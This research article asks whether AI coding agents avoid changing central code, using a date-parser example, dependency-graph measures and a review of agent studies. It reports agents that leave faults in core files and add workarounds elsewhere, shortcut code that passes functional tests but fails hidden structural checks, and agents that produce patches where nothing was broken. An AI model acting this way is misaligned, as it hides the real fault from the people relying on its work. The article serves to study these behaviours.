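# Do AI coding agents avoid changing core code?

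## What is core code, and when does leaving it alone count as avoidance?

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read, edit and run a software project's code. A person describes a fault or a missing feature, and the agent finds and changes the relevant files, then runs the program to see whether the change works. Core avoidance is when a fault is in a central file that much of the program relies on, and the agent leaves that file as it is and compensates in a less central one. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens across ordinary software projects, so most of the evidence comes from research on related questions. Avoidance also needs a careful definition, because experienced programmers leave central code alone all the time, and they are often right to.

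Programmers keep a project in a repository, a folder of files plus a record of every past change to them. A large program has thousands of files, each of which does a small part of the work and uses code in other files for the rest. A change to the repository is a patch, which lists the lines to remove and add in each file. Before writing a patch, a programmer or agent has to find the file, function or line that needs to change, a step researchers call localisation.

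Programmers check a patch by running tests, small programs that feed the software a known input and compare the output with the expected one. Target tests (often called "fail-to-pass" in research papers), which fail before the change and should pass after it, show whether the patch did its job. Regression tests (often called "pass-to-pass"), which pass before the change and should still pass after it, show whether the patch broke something that used to work. Researchers usually also have a reference patch, the change that the project's human developers made for the same task. It is useful for comparison, though other patches may be just as good.

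### One fault, two places to fix it

Suppose a company's billing software has a date parser, a file that turns typed dates such as 05/03/2026 into dates the program can calculate with. Forty other files use the parser, including the invoice file, which only two files use. The company writes the day first, so 05/03/2026 means 5 March. But when both numbers are 12 or lower, the parser takes the first one as the month, so it returns 3 May. A customer complains about a wrong due date on an invoice, and the company gives the complaint to a coding agent.

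The agent can repair the parser, which might take a line or two. This corrects the dates in the invoices and in the other 39 modules, some of which may have produced wrong payment reminders for months without anyone noticing. Or the agent can leave the parser alone and add a few lines to the invoice file that swap day and month back whenever the day is 12 or lower. This also corrects the invoices, but the other 39 modules still receive the wrong date, 3 May.

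The swap in the invoice file is a workaround, a change that removes a symptom for some cases and leaves its cause in place. When somebody eventually repairs the parser, the invoice file will receive the correct 5 March and turn it into 3 May, so the repair will break the invoices. Repairing the parser today also carries a risk that the workaround does not, because one of the other 39 modules may already contain a similar swap and would break in the same way.

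Tests may not distinguish the workaround from the correct repair. A target test that gives 05/03/2026 to the invoice file and checks for 5 March will pass after either patch. If an old regression test of the payment reminders has 3 May as its expected output, the workaround will pass it and the correct repair will fail. A test of the parser itself would tell the two patches apart, but the test suite may not include one.

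### Counting dependents

A dependency graph shows which parts of a program use which other parts. The 40 modules that use the date parser are its direct dependents. A module that uses the invoice file but never calls the parser is an indirect dependent, because a wrong date can still reach it through the invoice.

*Hidden Structure* (Baldwin, MacCormack and Rusnak, 2014) makes this map exact with a square table M, which lists a program's files along both sides and has a 1 wherever the row's file directly depends on the column's file. Multiplying M by itself gives the two-step dependencies, multiplying by M again gives the three-step ones, and so on. Adding M⁰, M¹, M² and the rest, then replacing every positive number with 1, produces a table V with a 1 wherever a chain of any length leads from one file to another. (M⁰ counts each file as depending on itself.) The sum of a file's column in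 V is its "visibility fan-in", the number of files that depend on it directly or indirectly. If the two modules above the invoice file do not use the parser themselves, and nothing uses them, the invoice file has a fan-in of 3 and the parser has one of at least 43. Dividing the sum of all fan-ins by the square of the number of files gives the "propagation cost", the average share of the program that a change to one file could affect.

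Baldwin and colleagues use "Core", capitalized, for the largest group of files in which every file depends on every other, directly or indirectly. In an early version of the Mozilla browser suite, the Core had 561 files, a third of the program. Another 448 files depended on the Core, and the Core depended on 225 "shared" files. The remaining files, about 450 in the periphery, had neither relationship with the Core. The researchers examined 1,286 software releases from 17 applications and found that 67% had one dominant Core and another 25% were borderline. The sample is mostly large systems in C and related languages, and they do not claim that it represents the industry.

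Folder names were a poor guide to where Core files are. In one version of Linux, the 118 Core files were spread over eight of the ten top-level folders, and 13 of the 23 files in the folder named "kernel" were not in the Core. Baldwin and colleagues also could not detect a dominant Core from direct dependencies alone. A person or agent who looks only at the files directly connected to a file can easily misjudge how much code depends on it.

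The date parser would not belong to a Core in this strict sense, because it uses almost nothing itself and so cannot be part of a circle of mutual dependence. It would count as shared if a Core file used it, and otherwise as peripheral in a program like Mozilla, where every Core file had a fan-in of 1,009. This classification makes sense for describing the overall shape of a program, but the number of other files a change can reach is more useful for judging a single patch. For that purpose, a core module is a file or component that many other parts depend on, directly or indirectly, and a peripheral module is one that few or no other parts depend on. There is no natural threshold for "many", since forty dependents is a lot in a program of 300 files but not in one of 12,000.

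Central files also seem to have disproportionately many defects. *Predicting Defects using Network Analysis on Dependency Graphs* (Zimmermann and Nagappan, 2008) proposed that managers use dependency graphs to identify central units, because these are more likely to have defects. Baldwin and colleagues cite other work linking tighter coupling between components with more frequent changes and more defects. Tasks that call for changing core code are therefore probably common.

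People also use "core" to mean important to the business, which a dependency graph may not show. The script that charges customers' cards every night may call other files without any file calling it. Its fan-in would then be 1, counting only itself, yet a mistake in it could cost the company more than a mistake in the date parser. The graph can also lack links that run outside the code. Baldwin and colleagues traced function calls and similar references between files, so two modules that exchange information only through a shared database would look unrelated.

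### Three conditions for core avoidance

A patch is a case of core avoidance when all of these hold:

1. The task calls for a change to a core module.
2. The agent could have made that change.
3. The agent left the core module as it was and changed other code instead.

The hard part is deciding whether a task calls for a core change. In the example it is easy, because the fault is in the parser and affects every module that reads dates. In a real repository, the natural evidence is the reference patch, which is imperfect. Murphy-Hill, Zimmermann and colleagues point out in *The Design Space of Bug Fixes and How Developers Navigate It* (2015) that researchers have traditionally assumed engineers fix a bug where the error was made, and that this is sometimes false. The human patch may itself be a workaround. So a reference patch to the invoice file would not prove that the fix belonged there,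 and even if the patch changed the parser, other solutions could also be valid.

An agent "could have made" a change to the parser if the parser is in the repository and the agent has permission to edit it. Restrictions that people place on the agent can remove that ability. The agent doesn't have to know that the fault is in the parser. Core avoidance describes behaviour, not motive, so an agent that patched the invoice file without ever opening the parser still meets the conditions. That agent failed to locate the fault. An agent that read the parser, noted the fault there and patched the invoice file anyway has a different problem, even if the two patches are identical.

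An agent that changes both files has not avoided the core, and neither has one that gives up and changes nothing. The opposite failing is over-editing, or changing more code than the task requires, such as rewriting the whole parser to correct one line.

### When the periphery is the right place

Human engineers face the same choice, and their reasons suggest when a peripheral change is legitimate. Murphy-Hill and colleagues interviewed 40 engineers at Microsoft about bugs they had recently fixed, sat in on six meetings where teams sorted bug reports, and surveyed more than 320 Microsoft engineers and 37 developers elsewhere. The median estimate was that 52% of bugs have more than one possible fix.

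The strongest influence on the engineers' choice of fix was the published interface, the part of a module that its developers have promised to keep stable for outside users. If the date parser belonged to a library that other companies download, and its documentation promised month-first dates, changing the parser would break programs that nobody at the billing company can see. In the survey, 89% of the Microsoft engineers said that avoiding such breakage usually or always influences their choice of fix. One interviewee thought the best fix for his audio bug was to change the Bluetooth standard, but too many products already depended on it.

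Another interviewee's case is very similar to the date parser. His program displayed disk sizes that were far too large because its lowest layer reported kilobytes where the user interface expected megabytes. He could have corrected the calculation in the lowest layer or divided by a thousand in any layer above it. He chose a higher layer because Microsoft discouraged changes to interfaces of that type, though he was confident that no other program used this one. The rule exists to protect outside users, and here there were apparently none, so careful reviewers could disagree about whether his patch was prudence or avoidance.

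Extension points, which are built to let developers add behaviour to a module without editing it, are a simpler case. If the parser let each module register its own date format, and a single supplier sent invoices with dates in an odd style, the right patch would register that style in the invoice file. The parser would not be at fault, and the task would not require a core change.

Sometimes the faulty code belongs to another project. Apache Beam, a framework for processing data, can run on top of a separate project called Flink. A Beam developer traced a memory problem to Flink, which he could not change directly, so he added code to Beam that clears a cache and noted that the cause should ultimately be fixed in Flink. *How do Programmers Fix Bugs as Workarounds?* (Yan, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) describes this case in a study of 200 bug reports from 81 open-source projects of the Apache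 Software Foundation. Developers had closed all 200 with the label "workaround". In 40% of them the problem lay in another project, in 23.5% it lay in the environment, such as the operating system or the network, and in 38.5% it lay in the project itself, though more than half of those problems were wrong settings. (Some reports fell into several categories.) Only 6.5% were flawed repairs, such as a patch that made a failing test pass by raising its time limit from five seconds to ten.

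On these figures, most workarounds look like a response to necessity, but relying on the label probably skews the results. A developer who quietly swaps day and month in an invoice file is likely to close the report as "fixed", and Yan and colleagues suspect that many workarounds go under other labels. Their search may therefore have missed the cases most like core avoidance.

Urgency is also a good reason to leave core code alone, at least for a day. If the invoices go out at five o'clock and it is now four, it makes sense to swap the dates in the invoice file today and repair the parser tomorrow. Of the Microsoft respondents, 72% said the phase of the release cycle usually or always influences their choice of fix, and 55% said the same of keeping the number of changed lines small. One engineer thought the design of a piece of code was questionable but fixed it in place because that was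 the "least disruptive" option. He would have removed the code if it had been early in the development cycle.

Other code is unsafe to change because it has no tests. Feathers (2002), in *Working Effectively With Legacy Code*, calls this legacy code, whatever its age. When there are several ways to make a change and no tests yet, he recommends starting with the one that needs the fewest changes, even if it is not the "right" one, because bringing a large area under test can take a very long time. The tests he then suggests writing treat the program's existing behavior as correct, which is one way a test expecting 3 May could arise.

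His later book of the same name adds techniques for putting new code beside old, which Needham (2009) summarises in *Book Club*. With a "sprout method", the programmer writes the new functionality as a separate method (a named block of code) and calls it from the existing code. A "sprout class" does the same with a class (a bundle of methods and data). With a "wrap method", the programmer renames the old method and gives its original name to a new method that does the new work and calls the old one.

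Wrapping the date parser would leave the tangled parsing code untouched and swap day and month in a new method around it. The added lines could be the same as in the invoice file's workaround, but they would correct the date for all 40 modules. This patch changes the core module, if only at its surface, so it is not core avoidance. Even so, Feathers (2004), in *Working Effectively with Legacy Code*, calls it "a shame" when programmers have to sidestep a long method this way, because the method stays as hard to understand as before.

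Temporary fixes also tend to stay. Beam's cache-clearing code was still there when Yan and colleagues looked at a later version, by then in a class named "Workarounds". In the Microsoft survey, 44% of respondents said that bugs with a suboptimal first fix never or rarely get the better fix later, while 14% said they usually or always do. Asked why they leave code alone that they think needs restructuring, engineers most often cited lack of time (74 mentions) and the risk of breaking something that works (52). These findings don't provide a human rate of core avoidance to compare agents with, because Murphy-Hill and colleagues asked what influences a fix, not how often it ended up away from the fault.

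## How can avoidance of core code be measured?

Measuring core avoidance requires tasks that call for a core change, plus a record of what the agent did with the core file. Researchers could get both from existing benchmarks, which are sets of tasks for comparing agents. Benchmarks built from real repositories usually include the reference patch, and an agent's log shows which files it opened and edited. The procedure could be:

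1. Restore the repository to its state just before the developers' change and compute its dependency graph.
2. Count how many files depend on each file, and treat those above some threshold, such as the top tenth, as core.
3. Select the tasks whose reference patch changes at least one core file.
4. Give the agent each task and record whether it opened the core file, edited it, or changed other code instead.

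Researchers must build the graph from the code as it was before the change, because a patch can alter the graph. If the developers split the date parser into two files, each file might have only 20 dependents. Researchers should also choose the threshold before they see any results, or they could pick whichever one produces the most striking number.

A study can count only direct dependents or include indirect ones. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan, 2026) adds up the number of modules that import each module a patch changes, then divides by the total number of imports in the repository. If the billing program has 800 imports, repairing the parser scores 40/800, or 5%, and patching the invoice file scores 2/800, or 0.25%. This measure leaves out indirect dependents. Including them can make core files impossible to rank, as in Baldwin and colleagues'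 Mozilla example, where all 561 Core files had the same fan-in. A study could report both counts.

The fourth step separates agents that never found the core file from agents that read it and then edited something else. In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) made this distinction for 16,758 agent runs, but did not score files by their dependents. They compared the files each agent viewed, the functions it read and the functions it edited with those in the reference patch. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 Python projects, they could classify 163 failed runs by OpenAI's GPT-5. In 11% of these, the agent read fewer than half of the relevant functions. In 21%, it read at least half but edited fewer than half. In the other 68%, it read and edited at least half but still got the patch wrong.

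The 21% category is the closest to avoidance of core code, but it also includes peripheral functions. It leaves out every workaround that passed the tests, because Kim and colleagues classified only failed runs.

### Core-edit recall

A simple measure for the selected tasks is core-edit recall:

core-edit recall = core files changed by both the agent and the reference patch ÷ core files changed by the reference patch

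If the developers changed two core files and the agent changed one of them, its core-edit recall on that task is 50%. *MobileDev-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of mobile app development, includes the same fraction for all the files the developers changed, core or not, among its measures and calls it "file recall".

File recall is lenient, because an agent that adds a comment to the date parser and puts the real change in the invoice file would get a perfect score. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) also includes "line recall", which checks whether the agent edited the same places within a file, and "edit recall", which requires the new text to match as well. Line recall would usually catch the added comment. Edit recall is too strict, because an agent could fix the parser correctly with different code and score zero.

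Suppose researchers give an agent 50 core tasks, each requiring a change to one core file, and 50 peripheral tasks with reference patches of similar size. The agent edits the required file in 35 core tasks (70%) and 45 peripheral tasks (90%).

The 70% alone is hard to interpret because agents also miss required files for reasons unrelated to dependents, such as a vague bug report or a second good place for the fix. We can estimate how often this happens from the peripheral tasks, where the agent missed the required file 10% of the time. At that rate, it would have edited the required file in 45 of the 50 core tasks instead of 35, which leaves ten misses to explain. If it had scored 70% on both sets, its problem would be finding the right file in general. The 20-point gap suggests that something about core files, or about the tasks that involve them, makes the agent less likely to edit them.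 With only 50 tasks in each set, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 5 to 35 points, so a real study would need more tasks.

The gap also doesn't measure how often the agent avoids core code. Suppose that, of the 15 core tasks where the agent missed the required file, it changed nothing in two, never opened the core file in six, and read the core file but edited another one in seven. The two tasks where it changed nothing don't meet the definition of avoidance. The other 13 do, if the task really needed a core change, but only in seven would we need to explain why the agent read the faulty file and left it alone.

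### Editing the core when only the periphery needed it

An agent could achieve perfect core-edit recall by editing every core file. Researchers therefore also need to count how often it edits a core file in a peripheral task where the developers did not. If that happens in 4 of the 50 peripheral tasks, the rate of unnecessary core edits is 8%. An agent that often misses core changes and often makes unnecessary ones is bad at judging where a change belongs. If it often misses core changes but rarely makes unnecessary ones, it is biased against editing core code.

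In *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance* (2026), a pilot study of 40 maintenance tasks, the agent left out 62 expected edits and made 56 extra ones. When the researchers told it what role each relevant file played in the change, these counts fell to 34 and 22. The initial counts were nearly equal, which doesn't look like a general reluctance to edit, but the reported totals don't separate core files from peripheral ones.

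A core edit that the developers didn't make may still be necessary for the agent's own solution. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) checked whether edits were necessary by undoing each one and rerunning the tests. On average, 11% of the pieces of code in an agent's patch turned out to be unneeded. Ordinary tests are not enough for this check, because by the tests alone, 33% of the pieces in human developers' patches also looked unneeded. A stricter version of the check reduced that to 3%.

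### The closest existing studies

No published study of ordinary software appears to have calculated core-edit recall or scored agents' edits by how many files depend on the code they changed. *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization* (Gyevnár and DeDeo, 2026) related agents' edits to the dependency graph in repositories of mathematical proofs, but it let the agents choose what to work on.

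Shayanfar and colleagues come closest to measuring this. They scored the reference patches of 2,487 Python tasks from five benchmarks and collected 14,922 runs by six agent configurations, three with Anthropic's Claude models and three with Alibaba's Qwen models. Successful runs tended to be on tasks whose reference patches changed code that was less central. The association between success and fan-in was significant for all six configurations but fairly weak, with a Cramér's V (0 means no association and 1 a perfect one) between 0.14 and 0.22. Success was more strongly associated with how evenly a change was spread across files, with values between 0.23 and 0.35.

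This is evidence that agents fail more on central code, which is different from avoiding it. In these data, an agent fails if it edits the right core file badly and succeeds if its workaround passes the tests. Shayanfar and colleagues also tested each characteristic separately, so the result for fan-in may partly reflect that some changes to central code span more files. More than half of the tasks came from a single benchmark.

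*What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) measured how close files are in the dependency graph. The files that an agent touched tended to be near each other, and proximity to them predicted well which other files the reference patch changed. But closeness can't distinguish a core edit from a workaround. The invoice file and the date parser are neighbours, so an edit to either one would count as being in the right area.

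### Other explanations for a gap

Some of the misses may be good solutions. Kim and colleagues looked at 350 tasks that at least two models had solved, and in 93.7% of them the successful patches changed exactly the same functions. That is more agreement than one might expect, since the Microsoft engineers estimated that about half of bugs have several possible fixes. However, these were easier tasks, and a benchmark's tests come from the project's own fix, so a valid fix elsewhere may be more likely to fail them. The safest approach is for experienced programmers to review each miss without knowing whether an agent or a human wrote the patch.

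Core files may also be longer, more complicated or more frequently changed than peripheral ones, and comparing patches of equal size doesn't remove these differences. Changing one line of a 3,000-line file is harder than changing one line of a 50-line file. Researchers could also match tasks on file length, complexity and the clarity of the bug report, but they would soon run out of close matches.

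An agent may also miss a core edit because it fails at localisation, which means finding the files that need changing. *LoLBench* (2026) tests agents on long tasks in large software systems, and localisation was the largest source of failure for 19 of its 28 agents. Usually the agent had reached some of the required files and missed others. Researchers could control for this by telling the agent which file to edit, but that changes its behaviour in other ways. *Is Agentic AI Ready for Real-World Hardware Engineering?* (2026) gave agents the list of files in the reference patch. The success rate of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose only from 38.6% to 39.9%. The list fixed 120 failed cases but caused 113 new failures, partly because the agent took it as an instruction to edit something. Naming the core file would probably raise core-edit recall for the same reason, so researchers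 would have to name the required file in the peripheral tasks as well.

Tests that don't catch workarounds also make it harder for researchers to decide which misses were valid. If they accept every patch that passes, they will count the swap in the invoice file as a good alternative and leave the avoidance out of their results. They need tests that exercise the core module through several of its dependents. Tests for leftover code also help, as does deletion recall, the share of the developers' removed lines that the agent also removes.

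People may also give agents easier tasks than they give human developers. This possibility makes comparisons of agents' and humans' everyday work much harder to interpret. A benchmark avoids this problem because the researchers choose the tasks.

### Moving the same fault between core and periphery

A controlled experiment could remove most of these differences by keeping the fault the same and changing only how much code depends on the faulty parser. Researchers would prepare two versions of the billing program. In the core version, 40 files import the date parser, as before. In the peripheral version, only the invoice file imports it, and the other 39 files read already converted dates from a database. The parser, the fault, the customer's complaint and the invoice file are identical in both versions, so both have the same correct one-line repair and the same workaround of a few lines.

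If the agent repaired the parser less often in the core version, the parser's length or complexity could not be the reason. The parser might still be easier or harder to find in that version, since a search for its name would return 39 more files. The agent's log would show whether it had opened the parser, and the researchers could tell the agent the filename in half of the runs of each version. An agent may act differently each time, so each version needs many runs. The experiment also needs many different programs, because even a hundred runs on one billing program would reveal little about other programs.

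The tests have to tell the two patches apart, and *SWE-Gate* (2026) offers a model for this. To build each task, an AI agent plants a bug in a real repository and writes two repairs. One restores the required behaviour but violates a requirement taken from human code review, and the other respects it. The task is valid only if the flawed repair passes the functional tests and fails a separate test of the requirement, while the sound repair passes both. For the date parser, the results would have to look like this:

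| State of the program | Test of the invoice date | Test of the parser itself |
|---|---|---|
| Before the researchers plant the fault | passes | passes |
| With the fault | fails | fails |
| With a swap in the invoice file | passes | fails |
| With the parser repaired | passes | passes |

The agent would see neither test. The correct repair should also break no existing test in either version, so that the agent has no practical reason to prefer the workaround. In a further set of runs, the researchers could add an old payment-reminder test that expects 3 May, to see whether the agent avoids changing the parser when the change would make a test fail. The design's main weakness is that planted faults are tidier than real ones, since a real fault in a core module may have years of workarounds built on top of it.

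### Needle in the Repo

Nobody seems to have run that experiment, but the benchmark *Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly combines small purpose-built programs with hidden checks. It tested whether AI systems' working changes also leave code easy to maintain. Each of its 21 C++ repositories came with a natural-sounding request that a system could meet either by following the program's structure or by taking a shortcut. Ten involved a single change and 11 a series of changes, each building on the last. Hidden functional tests checked whether the program worked, and a hidden structural check tested for signs of the shortcut.

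In one task, the agent must add a shorter way to write filters, such as "status=open, priority=3", to a program that already has a module for reading and validating them. The maintainable solution converts the short form and passes it to the existing module. The shortcut is to write a second parser with its own rules, which developers would then have to keep consistent with the original. The structural check searches for signs of a second parser, such as commands that convert text to numbers in the wrong place. None of the 23 configurations passed this task. The check may be too strict, although Zhu and colleagues tested their checks beforehand on sound solutions, shortcuts and near misses.

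Across all tasks, the configurations passed both kinds of check 36.2% of the time, and the best two solved 12 of the 21 tasks. The success rate was 53.5% for single changes and 20.6% for series of changes. The 11 configurations that worked as agents averaged 45.0%, compared with 28.2% for the 12 that used a model directly. The configurations did worst on the two tasks about avoiding unnecessary dependencies between modules, succeeding in 2 of 46 attempts.

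In 64 of the 483 attempts (13.3%), the code passed every functional test but failed the structural check. Those 64 make up 27% of the attempts that passed the functional tests. A benchmark with only functional tests would have accepted all 64, even though Zhu and colleagues consider such code hard to maintain.

The 13.3% does not measure how often agents avoid core code. In the filter task, the sound solution uses the shared module but need not change it. Another task asked for a widely used addition function to handle more types of number. Most configurations did edit the function, but they failed because they wrote a separate copy for each type instead of one general version. Some other checks penalise the opposite of avoidance, such as adding new behaviour to a central component that should have stayed simple.

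The setup was also unusual in that the agents could read the repository but not run any code, each configuration had one attempt per task, and the repositories were tiny compared with most real software. Zhu and colleagues present the benchmark as a way to diagnose particular weaknesses, not as a sample of ordinary programming work.

### How many files do agents change?

Much more data exists on agents' everyday work, mostly from pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers merge or reject. If agents avoided the core, one might expect their changes to be smaller and more local than humans' changes. Some of the data fit that. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) compared 31,268 pull requests by agents with 6,135 by humans. The median agent request changed three files in one directory, and the median human request changed four files in two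 directories. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also reports that humans' pull requests touch more files, with a medium-sized difference.

Other comparisons found little difference or the reverse. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared the number of files changed in equal samples of 2,275 merged pull requests by agents and by humans. It used Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random agent request changes more files than a random human one, minus the chance that it changes fewer. The overall value was −0.066, which is negligible. It was 0.255 for Claude Code, whose requests tended to change more files than humans' did, and −0.187 for GitHub Copilot, whose requests tended to change fewer. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues could not tell whether such differences came from the agents or from the tasks people gave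 them.

In commits, the individual saved changes that make up a pull request, AI use is instead associated with changing slightly more files. *Agentic Much?* (2026) found that the median was two files for both AI-assisted and human commits, but AI-assisted ones were about 15% less likely to change a single file and 30% more likely to change over 20.

Part of the disagreement may come from the kinds of files being counted. In *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026), a study of 1,240 repositories, AI-related commits changed a median of 7 files and a mean of 25.7, but only 43.6% of the files contained source code. Many of the rest were documentation or automatically generated. In *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, Soualhi and Suleiman (2026) found that between 18% and 25% of agents' merged pull requests changed only files such as documentation, tests and lists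 of software versions. They also found that one widely used dataset lacked file lists for 94.5% of Claude Code's pull requests in the period they studied, because GitHub doesn't supply the lists for very large changes. File counts that don't account for this gap will make Claude Code's changes look smaller than they are.

Even a perfect count of changed files and lines would not show how central the changed code is. The correct repair to the date parser and the workaround in the invoice file each change one file and a few lines, so they look the same in all of these comparisons. A pull request that changes 20 pages of documentation looks much broader than either, though no code depends on those pages.

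Researchers could also use the same data to restore each repository to its state before the pull request and count the dependents of every changed file. This would show whether agents work on less central code than humans do, but not whether they avoid the core, because an agent's pull request rarely comes with a human solution to the same task.

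## Where do agents choose to work when nobody tells them where?

Without a bug report to narrow down where it can usefully work, an agent has to decide for itself what to change. Gyevnár and DeDeo studied that decision in nine projects where mathematicians write proofs that a computer can check. At each point in a project's history, they asked three coding agents to take the next step, then compared the agents' edits with what the human contributors had done. The agents tended to stay out of the middle of the dependency graph more than the humans did. This is the closest direct evidence about core avoidance, but the middle of a proof is not quite the same as the core of a program.

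### Replaying nine proof projects

The projects use Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean project consists mainly of definitions, which Gyevnár and DeDeo take to include theorems and lemmas (smaller results that help prove a theorem). Each definition has a signature and a body. A theorem's signature is its claim, and its body is the proof.

Definitions refer to each other and form a dependency graph. Gyevnár and DeDeo call a definition a leaf if it refers to nothing else in the project. A root is a definition that nothing else refers to. In a proof that there are infinitely many primes, the definition of "prime" might be a leaf. A lemma about factorials refers to that definition, and the final theorem, which might be a root, refers to the lemma. The leaves are the project's foundations, and the roots are often the results it exists to prove, though some are abandoned experiments.

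Mathematicians can fill in these proofs in any order. They can write "sorry" where a proof is missing, and Lean will let them use the claim elsewhere as if they had proved it. Mathlib's *Control flow*, a page in the manual of Lean's main library, describes the marker as a temporary placeholder and notes that Lean prints a warning whenever a proof uses it. This makes the gaps in an unfinished project easy to find.

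The nine projects range from 57 to 1,768 commits. The largest by lines of code, a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, has 61 contributors. Gyevnár and DeDeo left out commits that merged separate lines of work or changed no Lean files. For each remaining human commit, they restored the project to its state just before the commit, hid the later history, and ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Codex with GPT-5.2. The prompt named the mathematical problem and asked the agent to "take the next step in advancing this project". Agents could work for any length of time. Every run started from the humans' version of the project, so an agent never had to work with edits it had made in earlier runs.

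### Agents mostly filled marked gaps

A "sorry", which marks a gap, appeared in 92% of the existing definitions that Claude Code modified, 80% of those Gemini modified and 59% of those Codex modified, but only 19% of those humans modified. Humans modified 5,129 definitions without a "sorry", compared with 718 for Gemini, 405 for Codex and 367 for Claude Code.

Filling gaps is a reasonable response to such a short prompt. A proof is incomplete as long as it contains a "sorry", and these markers are the only explicit list of remaining work. But humans often leave a gap on purpose. They may expect to change the claim, know that it is false as written, or be waiting for a result from another project. Between 25% (Codex) and 48% (Claude Code) of the gaps that agents chose to work on were in definitions whose signatures later changed, which means the agents were working on claims that the project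 went on to revise. ETH SRI, a computer science lab at ETH Zurich, describes a similar problem in ordinary software, where agents asked to fix a bug produce a patch even if there is nothing to fix.

Humans also edited the code around a gap. The largest share of their edits went to definitions two steps away in the dependency graph from a "sorry", the placeholder for a missing proof. A mathematician might restate a nearby lemma to make the missing proof easier, or notice that a later theorem needs a stronger claim. The agents worked on the gap itself. About three quarters of the definitions an agent edited had no direct link to anything else it edited in the same commit, compared with about a third for humans. The agents' individual edits also tended to be larger. Gyevnár and DeDeo call the typical agent commit a "self-contained block of proof text dropped into a single gap".

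The agents rarely removed anything. Humans removed 4,913 definitions, while the three agents removed 408, 618 and 57. Part of the human total is reorganisation, because the study counts renaming a definition or moving it to another file as one removal and one addition. But reorganising is also a way of revising existing work, and the agents did little of it. Gyevnár and DeDeo conclude that the agents treated the existing code as fixed scaffolding. Measuring deletion recall would be a way to look for the same habit in ordinary repositories.

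### The dip in the middle

If the gaps happened to be near the edges of the graph, agents that only looked for gaps would seem to avoid the middle. Gyevnár and DeDeo therefore used a logistic regression, which estimates how each feature of a definition changes the odds that someone modifies it when the other features are held constant. (The odds are the probability of a modification divided by the probability of no modification.) The features were whether the definition contained a "sorry", its length, whether it had been modified before, how unusual its signature and body were, and two distances.

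Leaf distance measures how far a definition is from the project's foundations. It is the number of steps on the shortest route from the definition to the farthest leaf it relies on. Root distance is the number of steps between the definition and the nearest of the project's main results. The model uses a definition's rank on each distance, from 0 for the closest to 1 for the farthest, and the square of that rank, so that the estimated effect can be a curve.

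For Claude Code, the leaf-distance coefficients add up to −4.87x + 4.67x², where x is the rank. This is the change in the logarithm of the odds compared with a definition at rank 0. It comes to −1.27 at rank 0.5 and −0.21 at rank 1. Raising e to those powers shows that the odds were 0.28 times as high in the middle as at the foundations, and 0.81 times as high at the far end. The curve is a U, with its lowest point near the middle. The same calculation for the others gives:

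| Odds compared with rank 0 | Leaf distance, rank 0.5 | Leaf distance, rank 1 | Root distance, rank 0.5 | Root distance, rank 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1.09 | 1.63 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Claude Code | 0.28 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Gemini | 0.71 | 1.39 | 0.76 | 1.28 |
| Codex | 0.54 | 3.24 | 0.30 | 1.41 |

Humans' odds rose slowly with leaf distance, the distance from the foundations, while all three agents' odds dipped and then rose again. The depth of the dip varies a lot. In root distance, Gemini's odds in the middle (0.76) were almost the same as the humans' (0.74), but Gemini's rose again far from the main results and the humans' did not. The exact shape of the curves shouldn't be taken too literally, since an equation with only x and x² can bend just once.

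Whether a definition contained a "sorry", which marks a gap, affected its odds of being modified far more than its location did. A "sorry" multiplied those odds by about 7 for humans, 40 for Codex, 155 for Gemini and 680 for Claude Code. Because 92% of Claude Code's modifications were to definitions with a gap, its curve probably reflects which gaps it chose to fill more than which finished definitions it chose to change. Choosing which gaps to fill is quite different from choosing between repairing a working date parser and patching an invoice file.

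Humans also favored long definitions more than agents did. For humans, the longest definitions had about nine times the odds of being worked on as the shortest ones, compared with 1.9 times for Claude Code and 1.6 times for Gemini. For Codex, the longest definitions had lower odds than the shortest. Gyevnár and DeDeo suggest that the long definitions in a mature project are likely to be hard-won proofs that contain most of the mathematical work.

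### Why might agents stay out of the middle?

The simplest explanation is that agents look for easy next steps. The prompt didn't ask for anything difficult, and a definition near the edge may be easier to finish. Gyevnár and DeDeo suggest two reasons why. First, definitions near the edges may look more like the Lean code in the agents' training data, partly because short pieces of code are more likely to have a close match there. Second, lemmas in the middle of a proof depend on many earlier choices, so they are more specific to that project. Statements become simpler again near the final theorem.

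A language model trained on Lean proofs provided a rough measure of how peculiar each definition was. It estimated the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) given the text before it, and definitions with less probable tokens counted as more "surprising". Claude Code's odds of modifying a definition with the most surprising signature were 0.43 times its odds for one with the least surprising signature. The ratio was 0.73 for Gemini and 0.69 for Codex, and humans showed almost no preference. This fits the idea that agents avoid unfamiliar claims. The Gemini result is less secure because it was not statistically significant when one of two other language models did the scoring.

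But peculiarity and length can't fully explain the dip, because the regression already adjusts for both. Either these measures are too crude to capture what makes the middle unfamiliar, or something else about the middle makes agents less likely to work there.

The agents were also more likely than humans to modify definitions with surprising bodies. Claude Code's odds of modifying a definition were 4.8 times as high for the most surprising bodies as for the least surprising, compared with 1.7 times for humans. When Claude Code rewrote a body that had no gap, the typical token became about 17% more probable, while human rewrites made almost no difference. So the agents would rewrite an unusual proof of an ordinary claim, but were less inclined to work on an unusual claim.

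*Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (2026) supports the idea that some parts are harder than others. In this case study, experts reviewed a proof project that an agent had written mostly on its own. After the review, the agent could handle requests with a clear local target, but it had much more trouble with open-ended ones, such as building a usable interface for other mathematicians. The experts found that its definitions, meaning new concepts rather than theorems, were its weakest point. Definitions are often foundations. If agents chose the work they were good at, one might expect them to avoid foundations too, but in Gyevnár and DeDeo's study they didn't. However, a leaf can also be an easy lemma.

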